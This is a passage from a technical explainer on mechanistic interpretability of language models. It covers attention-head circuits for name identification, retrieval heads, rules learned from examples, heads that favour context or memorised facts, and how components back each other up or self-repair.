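They could steer the name movers in two ways, by signalling the name to avoid or by signalling its position in the sentence. To separate these, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that changed one or both signals. The table shows this for a sentence with the names John, Mary, John, in that order:

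| Names in the sentence that supplies the patch | Position to avoid | Name to avoid | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, John | First | John | 3.55 |
| Alice, Bob, Alice | First | Unrelated | 2.45 |
| Mary, John, Mary | First | Mary | 1.77 |
| Mary, John, John | Second | John | −0.99 |
| Alice, Bob, Bob | Second | Unrelated | −1.96 |
| John, Mary, Mary | Second | Mary | −3.16 |

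Changing the position signal always makes the wrong name more likely than the right one, even if the name signal is still correct. Changing only the name signal narrows the gap, but the right name remains more likely. Wang and colleagues approximate the results as $2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{name}}$, where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the opposite one, and $S_{\text{name}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. The position signal seems to be relative, since adding a longer opening to the sentence didn't change the result.

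The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so an earlier head must have brought the position of the first one there. Wang and colleagues patched the paths to the S-inhibition heads' values and found two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads. They later found three more heads, with less regular attention patterns, by patching the paths to the S-inhibition heads' keys. When they patched the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction groups from sentences with a changed position, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Patching from sentences with different names in the same positions caused less than 8% of that fall. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore supply the position signal but not the name signal. Wang and colleagues then found the two previous-token heads by patching the paths to the induction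 heads' keys at "and".

In the "Nathan" example, induction heads help predict the token that followed the current token earlier in the text, but in this circuit their output carries the position of the repeated name's first occurrence to later heads.

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. But they found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the circuit doesn't include everything the model can use for the task. They left the MLP layers in place. Removing any one MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together destroyed the behaviour.

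The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model identifies John by the repetition of his name, repeating Mary's name as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave" made the model prefer "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

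*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task, and studies the roughly one in five prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong in its run. Wang and colleagues reported a much lower error rate, but they required only that the model prefer the right name to the wrong one. Their circuit may also be specific to the small model. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, they again found only a few heads with a large direct effect on the output, but some of these didn't attend to either name.

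### Retrieval heads

The names in these sentences are only a few words apart. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the needle-in-a-haystack test to find heads that retrieve information from much longer texts. They inserted a sentence (the needle) into an unrelated text of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asked the model a question about it. One needle was a statement that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

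A head scores a hit if, while the model generates a token of the needle, the head's highest attention weight is on that same token in the text. Its retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens for which this happens:

$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{\text{needle tokens the head copies}}{\text{all needle tokens}}$$

Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and called a head a retrieval head if it scored above 0.1. In all the model families they tested, only 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold. Chat models and long-context models had largely the same retrieval heads as the base models they came from.

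The score uses only attention weights and output tokens, so it doesn't show that these heads cause the answer. To test this, Wu and colleagues masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, and every model scored below 50 on the needle test. Masking 50 random heads did much less damage, so the models are unlikely to fail simply because they have lost 50 heads. Models without their retrieval heads still wrote fluent sentences but gave wrong answers, such as going to the beach or visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.

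Masking retrieval heads also hurt step-by-step reasoning and question answering on recent news articles, both of which require the model to refer back to earlier text. It made little difference when the model answered general-knowledge questions directly.

The original score for identifying these heads counts only literal copying, so it can miss a head that finds the right passage without attending to the exact token the model is about to write. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much each head attends from the question to the relevant passage, using 70 examples from a realistic task. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this score were also in the top 32 by the original score. Masking the new top 32 caused almost complete failure on the needle test, while masking the original 32 caused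 a much smaller decline.

The set of active heads also changes from token to token. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an average of 13 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads copied from the needle at any one step, but 238 did so at least once. They ran each step twice, first to identify the active heads and then with those heads masked. Masking them did more damage than masking the same average number of heads from a fixed ranking or at random. The comparison somewhat favours their method, since it selects heads for attending to the token the model is about to produce. Still, the result shows that a fixed list can leave out heads that matter at a particular step.

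A model can also fail even when its retrieval heads attend to the right place. In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a list of connections in a network and asked it to follow a path. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy on single steps fell from over 90% to about 20%. For most steps, the right connection still ranked in the top 5% by the retrieval heads' attention, but the amount of attention on it fell sharply. When Ye and colleagues increased every head's attention to the tokens favoured by the retrieval heads, performance on several long-context tasks improved.

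Zhu, Li and colleagues changed the amount of attention more directly in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025). They gave Llama-3.2-3B 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and selected the 20 heads that normally attended most to that document. Raising these heads' attention to the document increased accuracy from 59% to 91.6%, and lowering their attention reduced accuracy to 32.0%. Raising attention in fewer than 20 random heads improved accuracy by less than 0.3%. This method required the researchers to label the relevant document. Without that label, they added learned vectors to the heads' queries and keys, which raised accuracy to only 67.1%.

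### A rule learned from examples

Models can also find the right word by applying a rule they infer from examples in the prompt. Wessel studied prompts made of three-word patterns. Under the rule ABA, the third word repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. After ABA examples such as "cat dog cat", the model has to complete "sun map" with "sun".

Earlier work had described a circuit for this task with three stages of attention heads. Abstraction heads convert words into roles, such as "same as the first word". Symbolic induction heads use these roles to predict the role of the missing word, and retrieval heads find the word that has this role. (This use of "retrieval head" doesn't depend on Wu and colleagues' score.)

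Wessel needed to separate heads that carry the rule from heads that carry the answer, so she used pairs of prompts with different rules but the same answer:

- **ABA:** "cat dog cat", then "sun map" (answer: "sun")
- **ABB:** "dog cat cat", then "map sun" (answer: "sun")

Suppose a researcher patches a head from the ABA prompt into the ABB prompt. If the head carries the answer, the model should still say "sun". If it carries the rule, the model should apply ABA to "map sun" and say "map", which is not the answer to either original prompt.

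With this test, Wessel found the circuit in Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B after only one example. In Gemma, more examples mostly strengthened the same heads, in some cases eightfold, and accuracy on ABA rose from 17% with one example to 99% with ten. She then patched activations from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one example or none. The donor prompts followed the same rule and, except in the shuffled condition, ended in the same words. These are Gemma's accuracies on ABA:

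| Patched heads | No examples | One example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 16.5% |
| Symbolic induction heads | 31.0% | 70.5% |
| Symbolic induction heads, shuffled donor | 23.0% | 54.0% |
| Retrieval heads | 17.5% | 67.0% |
| All available stages | 56.0% | 87.5% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 0.5% | 9.0% |

Random heads gave no improvement in Gemma, but in Llama they raised accuracy with one example from 59.5% to 66.5%. Gains of a few points in Llama may therefore have nothing to do with the circuit.

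The shuffled donor follows the same rule but uses entirely different words. An ordinary donor has the same answer as the prompt that receives the patch, so some of the improvement could come from inserting that answer directly. Wessel argues against this partly because patching all stages leaves accuracy below the 99% that the model reaches with ten examples, but partially inserting the answer could also produce that result. The shuffled donor is better evidence because it doesn't contain the answer. In Llama, it worked as well as the ordinary donor with one example, at 83% for both. In Gemma and Qwen, it produced about 69% and 52% of the ordinary donor's improvement, which suggests that their symbolic induction heads carry some information about the particular words as well as the rule.

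Wessel also tested whether the retrieval heads depend on a signal from earlier heads. She added up the average outputs of 29 important heads in Gemma, multiplied the sum by 25, and inserted the result at layer 12 on prompts without examples. Accuracy on ABA rose from 1% to 86%, but fell to 13% when she also set the retrieval heads' outputs to zero. Without the multiplication, accuracy reached only 2%, so the experiment shows that the retrieval heads can use such a signal, but not that the model normally produces one this strong.

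## Telling information in the prompt from facts in memory

In the needle tests and word patterns above, the answer could only come from the prompt. Often a model could also have learned the answer in training, so a correct answer doesn't show which source it used. If the prompt contains "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" and the model answers "Warsaw", it may have copied the city from the prompt or recalled it from training.

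To tell whether an answer comes from the prompt or from memory, researchers put a false fact in the prompt. In the earlier example that names London as the capital of Poland, the in-context answer, "London", has to come from the prompt, and the memorised answer, "Warsaw", has to come from training. An attention head that pushes the output towards the in-context answer is called a context head, and one that pushes it towards the memorised answer is called a memory head.

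The model's answer shows whether it used the prompt or its memory, but only if the prompt contradicts what the model has memorized. A model may handle a false sentence differently from a true one, and it can also give an answer that matches neither source.

### One memory head in Pythia

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, built 62,992 such prompts by pairing countries with the capitals of other countries. They mainly studied Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public, so they could count how often each name occurs in it. The models gave the memorised answer more often when the country was common in the training text, and the in-context answer less often when the false city was common, such as Beijing. Larger models also gave the memorised answer more often than smaller ones.

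To find the heads involved, Yu and colleagues first used direct logit attribution on 200 of the prompts to measure how much each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B added to the logit of the in-context city relative to the memorised one. Some heads consistently added more to the logit of either the in-context or the memorised city, but this alone doesn't show that they change the answer.

To test for causal effects, Yu and colleagues multiplied a candidate head's value vectors by a constant factor and let the model generate an answer. They kept the memory head (head 7 in layer 15) and the context head (in layer 19, with three different head numbers in the paper) that had the strongest effects, and tested both on the full set of prompts. Multiplying the memory head by −0.7 raised the share of in-context answers from 26% to 86.2% (88% in the abstract) and cut memorised answers from 43% to 4%. The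 other interventions had much smaller effects. Strengthening the memory head raised memorised answers to about 50%, and strengthening the context head raised in-context answers by 12 points.

These results may have a less interesting explanation. Before the intervention, 31% of the answers named neither city, and afterwards about 10% did. At least 21 of the 60 percentage points gained therefore came from prompts that the model had not been answering from memory. Many of its original answers to these prompts just repeated the country, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda".

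The intervention also changed the form of the answers. The number that began by repeating the prompt's own words ("The capital of ...") rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of these went on to name the false city, which accounts for nearly all the in-context answers after the intervention. The head's weights may explain the change, since they mostly promote place names and other geographical words. Reversing the head would then make "Antigua" less likely as the first word of the answer and "The" more likely, and a model that has started to repeat the prompt's sentence tends to finish it. Yu and colleagues also suspect that the intervention encourages copying, but they didn't test this.

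### What a negative factor shows

Multiplying a head by −0.7 does more than remove it. It makes the head push in the opposite direction, which it may never do on ordinary prompts of this kind. Suppose the memory head contributes −3 to the logit of "London" minus the logit of "Warsaw", and everything else contributes $r$. With a factor of $\alpha$, and ignoring any reaction by later components, the logit difference is

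$$D(\alpha) = r - 3\alpha$$

Here are two invented models that differ only in $r$:

| | Normal run ($\alpha = 1$) | Head removed ($\alpha = 0$) | Head reversed ($\alpha = -0.7$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, $r = 1$ | −2, Warsaw | 1, London | 3.1, London |
| Model B, $r = -1$ | −4, Warsaw | −1, Warsaw | 1.1, London |

In model A, the head determines the answer, while model B would output "Warsaw" even without the head. Reversing the head's output flips the answer in both models, so a flipped answer shows that the direction of the head's output can control the answer, but not that it normally does. Removing the head distinguishes the two models.

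Yu and colleagues note that the head probably has other functions, and that other heads probably share this one. When they applied the same heads and factors to CounterFact, which covers many kinds of facts, in-context and memorised answers both became less common. This failure would be expected of a head that promotes place names. In another sample of prompts, they found a different head, in layer 11, with a similar effect on capitals but weights that were harder to interpret.

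### Removing heads instead of reversing them

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, set heads to zero, which avoids the problem with negative factors. They first looked for where the two sources meet in GPT-2 XL by blocking the last token's attention to one part of the prompt at a time. Information about the question reached the last token first, and information from the false statement reached it in later layers. When the model was giving the memorised answer, blocking attention to the false city made that answer more likely, while blocking attention to the country's name in the same sentence made it less likely. The last token apparently copies the in-context answer from the city and extracts the memorised one from the country.

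They then scored every head by path patching. The corrupted prompt replaced the false city with a placeholder for an unknown word, and the score was the resulting change in the difference between the two answers' probabilities. To make a model rely on memory, they removed the heads that worked against the memorised answer, and they did the reverse to make it rely on context. Across eight models, the average share of memorised answers rose from 49.7% to 93.7%, and in a separate test the share of in-context answers rose from 50.3% to 88.8%.

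Jin and colleagues selected the heads using capitals only and tested them on other relations. From the results they conclude that they had found "universal memory and context heads". The transfer was uneven, though:

| Share of memorised answers | GPT-2 XL before | GPT-2 XL after | LLaMA2-7B before | LLaMA2-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 59.2% | 97.9% | 46.3% | 98.1% |
| Official languages | 42.2% | 74.4% | 18.8% | 73.7% |
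| Countries | 37.2% | 50.9% | 52.9% | 76.9% |
| Continents | 41.5% | 53.1% | 30.9% | 90.5% |

All four relations are geographical, so even perfect transfer between them couldn't rule out that the heads specialise in places. Better evidence comes from open-domain questions with retrieved passages, where removing heads improved the models' recall of the correct answers by 6.2% on average. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may do other things, and that the study didn't test how removing them affects the model's general abilities.

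### Recalling one answer or suppressing the other

An attention head can make the memorised answer more likely without retrieving it, by lowering the logit of the competing answer in the prompt. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found this in GPT-2 small. The study used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", built from 10,000 CounterFact facts that the model completes correctly without the first sentence. When that sentence was included, the model ranked the false answer above the true one 96% of the time.

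Ortu and colleagues projected each component's output onto the two answers. Attention layers contributed more than MLP layers to the false answer's lead. The most active heads all attended to "Google", including those that favoured "Apple". The heads that favoured "Apple" mostly lowered the logit of "Google" and did little to raise that of "Apple". They resemble the negative name movers in the circuit for John and Mary.

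The projections are observational, but Ortu and colleagues also intervened on the model. When they multiplied the attention weights of a few of these heads on the false answer, the model gave the true answer substantially more often. More attention to the false statement can thus make a model less likely to repeat it, which one would not guess from an attention map.

A head that suppresses the prompt's answer counts as a memory head if heads are classified by their effect on the output, though it needn't carry any memorised information. In the capitals task, where the prompt falsely gives London as the capital of Poland, a head that extracts "Warsaw" from "Poland" and a head that suppresses "London" could get the same logit difference score. If the prompt gave the true capital instead, the first head would support the correct answer and the second would work against it.

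### Heads that change sides

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether heads keep their roles when the false statement takes a different form. They used Gemma, an open model from Google, and questions about capitals. In one condition, the prompt contained a single false sentence. In the other, it contained a coherent paragraph that supported the same false claim. They set heads to zero one at a time and measured the change in the probability of each answer. These are the four heads whose removal most helped the in-context answer in the one-sentence condition:

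| Removed head | One sentence: in-context answer | One sentence: memorised answer | Paragraph: in-context answer | Paragraph: memorised answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

Removing the last two heads helps the in-context answer in the one-sentence condition but hurts it in the paragraph condition, so they act as memory heads in the first case and context heads in the second. Li and colleagues reverse the labels, calling all four heads "context heads" in the one-sentence condition, which doesn't fit the way they ranked them. The change in effect is the same under either labelling. General damage from zeroing the heads can't easily explain it, because the memorised answer became more likely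 as the in-context answer became less likely.

Whole layers were no more consistent. Li and colleagues also removed the attention output, the MLP output or both at each of 26 layers, and counted how often this helped the memorised answer when the prompt contained a false sentence, a false paragraph or no false statement. Removing the attention output helped consistently across the three conditions at six layers, and removing the MLP output did so at one. Removing both did not help consistently at any layer.

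Removing more heads also did not always work better. With the false paragraph, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the single best head raised this to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it to only 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that changes in earlier layers alter what later heads do. Their steering method therefore uses only heads that help with every type of prompt. It records those heads' outputs in an ordinary run and adds scaled copies of them in a second run.

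### A role under one prompt format

Even small changes to the prompt can determine whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the behavioural tests of Yu and colleagues on 31 models. They confirmed that larger models tend to rely more on memory, though the strength of the trend varied between model families. The effect of a country's frequency replicated clearly in 17 of the models but was absent in Qwen3-32B, the largest one tested.

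The wording of the question mattered more than either. With the original question-and-answer format, Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital 0% of the time. When "Of course, the capital of Poland is" replaced the question, after the same false sentence, it gave the memorised capital 95% of the time. Wording made a difference of only 7 to 16 points in the old GPT-2 models that many patching studies use. Inserting 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised in-context answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered them by 39 points in one of the Ministral models.

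Instructions have a similar effect in commercial models. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, a false sentence and a question. When told to answer only from the document, the models followed the false sentence almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

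Neither study intervened on heads, so the models might use the same heads in every format and vary only how strongly each one acts. But a slight change in wording may switch the source of a model's answer between the prompt and memory, so a ranking of heads from a single format may not hold for others.

The evidence favours treating "context head" as a role that a head plays under a given prompt format. A head's weights determine a lower-level operation, such as copying the word it attends to, lowering that word's logit or promoting place names. Whether this operation helps the in-context answer depends on where the head attends and what text is there. When Jin and colleagues put a true statement about the capital before the false one, GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6% of the time, and blocking attention suggested that it copied the city from the first statement instead of recalling it.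 A head that copies cities from the prompt would favour the in-context answer when the prompt contains only the false statement and the memorised answer when the true statement comes first, while performing the same operation in both cases.

Some heads do keep the same role across several formats. Li and colleagues found enough of them to build a method that worked on 11 datasets, and the heads that Jin and colleagues found using single sentences transferred to longer documents. For these heads, the label is a useful summary of what they do in the formats tested.

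### A direction that sets reliance on context

The model's choice between context and memory might also depend on a signal that many heads respond to. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for such a signal using pairs of prompts with the same false statement, containing "London", and the same question about France. The prompts differ only in whether they tell the model to follow the context or to rely on what it already knows, so patching between them can only bring in the instruction and its effects.

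After fine-tuning models on this task, they found a one-dimensional subspace in a single layer that controls the choice. If $u$ is a vector of length one in that direction, setting the subspace to a value $c$ changes the state $h$ to

$$h' = h + (c - u \cdot h)\,u$$

and leaves everything at right angles to $u$ as it was. One value of $c$ makes the model follow the context and another makes it rely on memory. This is a much narrower intervention than replacing a whole activation, although patching a subspace can produce misleading results of its own, which a later section explains.

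Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, found a direction without fine-tuning. They wrote pairs of sentences containing a false answer. For a question about the continent on which Elkhorn Ridge lies (Antarctica), one sentence placed it in the Americas, and the other mentioned the Americas in a remark about gardening. They averaged the model's states over thousands of sentences of each kind and took the difference:

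$$v = \mu_{\text{irrelevant}} - \mu_{\text{relevant}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ should make the model ignore the sentence and recall the answer from memory, and a negative $\alpha$ should make it copy from the sentence. In three small models, $\alpha = -3$ was enough to induce copying, but inducing recall required $\alpha = 30$. In Gemma2-2B, which they examined most closely, they could induce copying by adding the vector at the false answer, the subject or the last token, with little effect on fluency. They could induce recall only by adding it at the false answer, and the text became noticeably less fluent. Adding the vector there reduced later attention to the false answer and increased attention to the subject.

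Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall. "Easier" refers to the size and placement of the intervention, since recall had the higher success rates. On one set of questions, Gemma2-2B reached at most 66% correct recall and 34% copying. The recall test has to overcome a confidently worded false statement, while the copying test starts from a vague sentence that the model normally ignores. The prompts also instructed the models to copy the answer from the context whenever it was there, which may have made copying easier to trigger, a limitation Farahani and colleagues acknowledge.

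Yu and colleagues also found it harder to make Pythia recall a memorised answer than copy one from the prompt. Jin and colleagues didn't see this asymmetry when they removed attention heads. Their removals increased memorised answers slightly more than in-context ones, so the asymmetry may depend on the intervention as well as the model.

### Stopping recall before it starts

Most of these studies look at heads that write to the last token, where both answers may already be available. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found that context can act earlier, by preventing the model from recalling the fact. They studied models that accept images as well as text. Each prompt contained a false statement in text, such as one placing the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo, then either the landmark's name or a picture of it, and then a question.

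The models generally relied more on memory when they saw a picture than when they read a name. When asked where buildings are located, Gemma-3-12B gave the memorised answer 2% of the time for names and 83% for pictures. The gap varied a lot between models and questions, and Gemma-3-27B showed almost none. Missing knowledge doesn't explain the gap, because Paraselli and colleagues kept only items that the model could recognise and answer correctly without the false statement.

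They traced its cause in three steps, using the log probability of the memorised answer minus that of the in-context answer as their measure:

1. **MLP ablation.** They removed the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at the tokens of the name or picture. For pictures, this shifted the model strongly towards the in-context answer when the MLP layers were early or in the middle. For names, it made much less difference.
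2. **Attention masking.** They stopped the name or picture tokens from attending to the false statement, starting from the first layer. For names, the model moved strongly towards the memorised answer. When they repeated this but restored the MLP outputs at those tokens to their values from the unmasked run, most of the shift disappeared. For pictures, masking had little effect.
3. **Back-patching.** They took the picture's states from a late layer, in a run without the false statement, and inserted them at the first layer. Memorised answers fell to nearly the same level as for names.

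The second step shows that most of the effect of attention to the false statement passed through the MLP layers, which recall less about the Eiffel Tower when the name's tokens already contain information from that statement. If attention had only brought "Tokyo" to the name's position, restoring the MLP outputs would have changed little. For pictures, Paraselli and colleagues argue that the model recognises the landmark too late, after the MLP layers have begun to recall the fact.

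Back-patching is weaker support for this explanation of the delay. The early layers don't normally receive such fully processed states, so they might fail to recall the fact for that reason rather than because of the false statement. However, a test without patching is consistent with the explanation. When the false statement referred to a picture instead of a name, memorised answers became more common for questions with names. They became less common for questions with the same picture and, less reliably, for questions with a different picture of the same landmark. The match between the statement and the question seems to matter more than whether the entity is a picture.

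This also limits what a search for context heads at the last token can find. If the MLP layers never recall the true location, memory heads have nothing to retrieve, and the model may give the in-context answer with little competition from the true one in the later layers.

### Removing one retrieved sentence

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. The passages are usually true, so the answer alone doesn't reveal whether the model used them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, therefore removed one sentence at a time and measured how the model's predictions changed for each token of its original response. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

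$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the probability distributions over the next token with and without the sentence, and KL is the KL divergence. The sentence's score is the sum over all tokens of the response. In one example, the model answered that a mosquito has two wings, and a sentence that mentioned "a pair of wings" had the highest score. Removing that sentence changed the next-token distribution most at the word "two" in the response.

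They suggest that if every score is low, the model is answering from memory or the passages are irrelevant. Scores can also be low when two sentences state the same fact, because removing either one changes little even if the model depends on having one of them.

To locate components, they applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head and MLP layer, with and without the top-scoring sentence. The readouts that changed most came mainly from heads in the upper layers and MLP layers in the middle and upper layers. A large change in an MLP layer's readout means that the layer processes something attention heads have already brought to its position. Because the intervention is on the input, a change shows only that a component responds to the removal, and that response may not matter for the answer.

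They checked this by ablation. Masking the ten highest-ranked heads changed the output by an average of 2.23 on their measure, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. The random sets varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.76, so some of them probably did as much damage as the chosen heads. In a more specific test on 200 questions, they partly turned down the five highest-ranked heads and MLP layers whenever these pushed the output away from the response. Qwen2-7B then contradicted a correct answer in its context 8.2% of the time, down from 13.4%, a difference of about ten answers, with almost no loss of factual accuracy. Turning down random components reduced the rate only to 12.7% and made the answers less accurate.

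## When components back each other up or depend on each other

Removing a component that clearly contributes to an answer sometimes changes almost nothing. Wang and colleagues found this in their circuit for the John and Mary task. When they removed all three name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Other heads had started writing the name instead. To find them, Wang and colleagues repeated their search for heads that directly affect the logits, this time in the damaged model, and labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". Only four of these resemble name movers in the intact model. Two others copy both names about equally, and the last two mostly copy "John".

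Backups also make it harder to check a proposed circuit. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, and either one is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one of them can show that it performs as well as the whole model, yet has missed half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. They remove the same set of components $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$, and compare the average logit differences $F$ that remain:

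$$\text{incompleteness} = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

If $C$ is one of the two identical circuits and $K$ is all of $C$, removing $K$ leaves nothing of the circuit, but the model still works, so the score is high. The 26-head circuit had low scores when $K$ was a random set or one whole group of heads. A greedy search for bad cases found sets with scores up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

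### Self-repair in larger models

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

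Researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, as in direct logit attribution. The total effect is the fall in that logit when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt and the later layers recompute. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though the replacement also takes information away from later layers, which would be expected to make the total effect at least as large.

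McGrath and colleagues traced this to two responses in later layers. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer after they removed an earlier one. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. The two responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

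$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit when the head is replaced, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, across several families of models. But the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes removing a helpful head even raised the right answer's logit.

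Some of this repair involves no other component at all. Before the unembedding matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. If the removed head pointed in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the stream, and the model divides everything that remains by a smaller number $S'$. The change in the logit from this alone is

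$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

With a logit of 10, a head that contributed 0.5, and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

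Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that normally counteract the head. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But this neuron varied between prompts, and Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single clean explanation.

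Rushing and Nanda suggest that some self-repair occurs because several heads may be able to do the same job, and the first one to do it may also signal to later heads that the job is done. This explanation doesn't require a mechanism for handling damage, which a model never meets in ordinary use. The backup name movers do copy names on ordinary text. They also began to copy names in the John and Mary task when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But induction heads and previous-token heads didn't seem to be repaired, so this explanation probably doesn't cover every kind of head.

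### Backups that were active all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating components usually don't switch on when something is removed. They gave four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, statements to judge as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of just deleting these core neurons, they varied the strength of their signal, $\lambda$, from 1 (the normal run) through 0 (no information about the verdict) to −1 (the signal from the opposite statement). At each strength they measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

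$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

If a later component compensates only after the core neurons fail, its contribution should stay flat as $\lambda$ falls and then rise, whereas if it always opposes them, its contribution should follow a line with a negative slope. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the results at two others fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

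This is good evidence that much of the compensation on this task consists of opposition ending. It is weaker evidence that self-repair in general has this one explanation, because Ahmad and colleagues mostly studied a single task and selected components by whether their weights promote or suppress words related to truth. They also tested the John and Mary circuit, where seven of the ten heads that their intervention could affect followed the same pattern.

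### Two rocks and one bottle

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies an example from the philosophy of causation to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause. This is called overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be, the case is called preemption. Mueller classes backup heads as an example of preemption.

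Preemption is easier to uncover than overdetermination, because a researcher who already knows about Suzy can stop her throw and watch Billy's rock hit the bottle. With overdetermination, nothing indicates which components to remove together, and trying every combination is impossible in a large model. Mueller recommends also inserting activations where they are normally absent, as denoising does. This would find both components in the earlier OR table, but not a perfectly preempted backup. Such a backup does nothing in the clean run, so inserting its clean activation would restore nothing.

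It is unclear how often overdetermination occurs, and Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. When several components push towards the same answer, their effects usually add up, and removing any one of them has a measurable effect.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, built a search method around removing the known components first. The researcher supplies a set $S$, such as the three name movers. For every other head $u$, the method measures how much removing $u$ changes the model's output, once with $S$ intact and once with $S$ already gone. The score is the growth:

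$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of } u \text{ without } S \;-\; \text{effect of } u \text{ with } S$$

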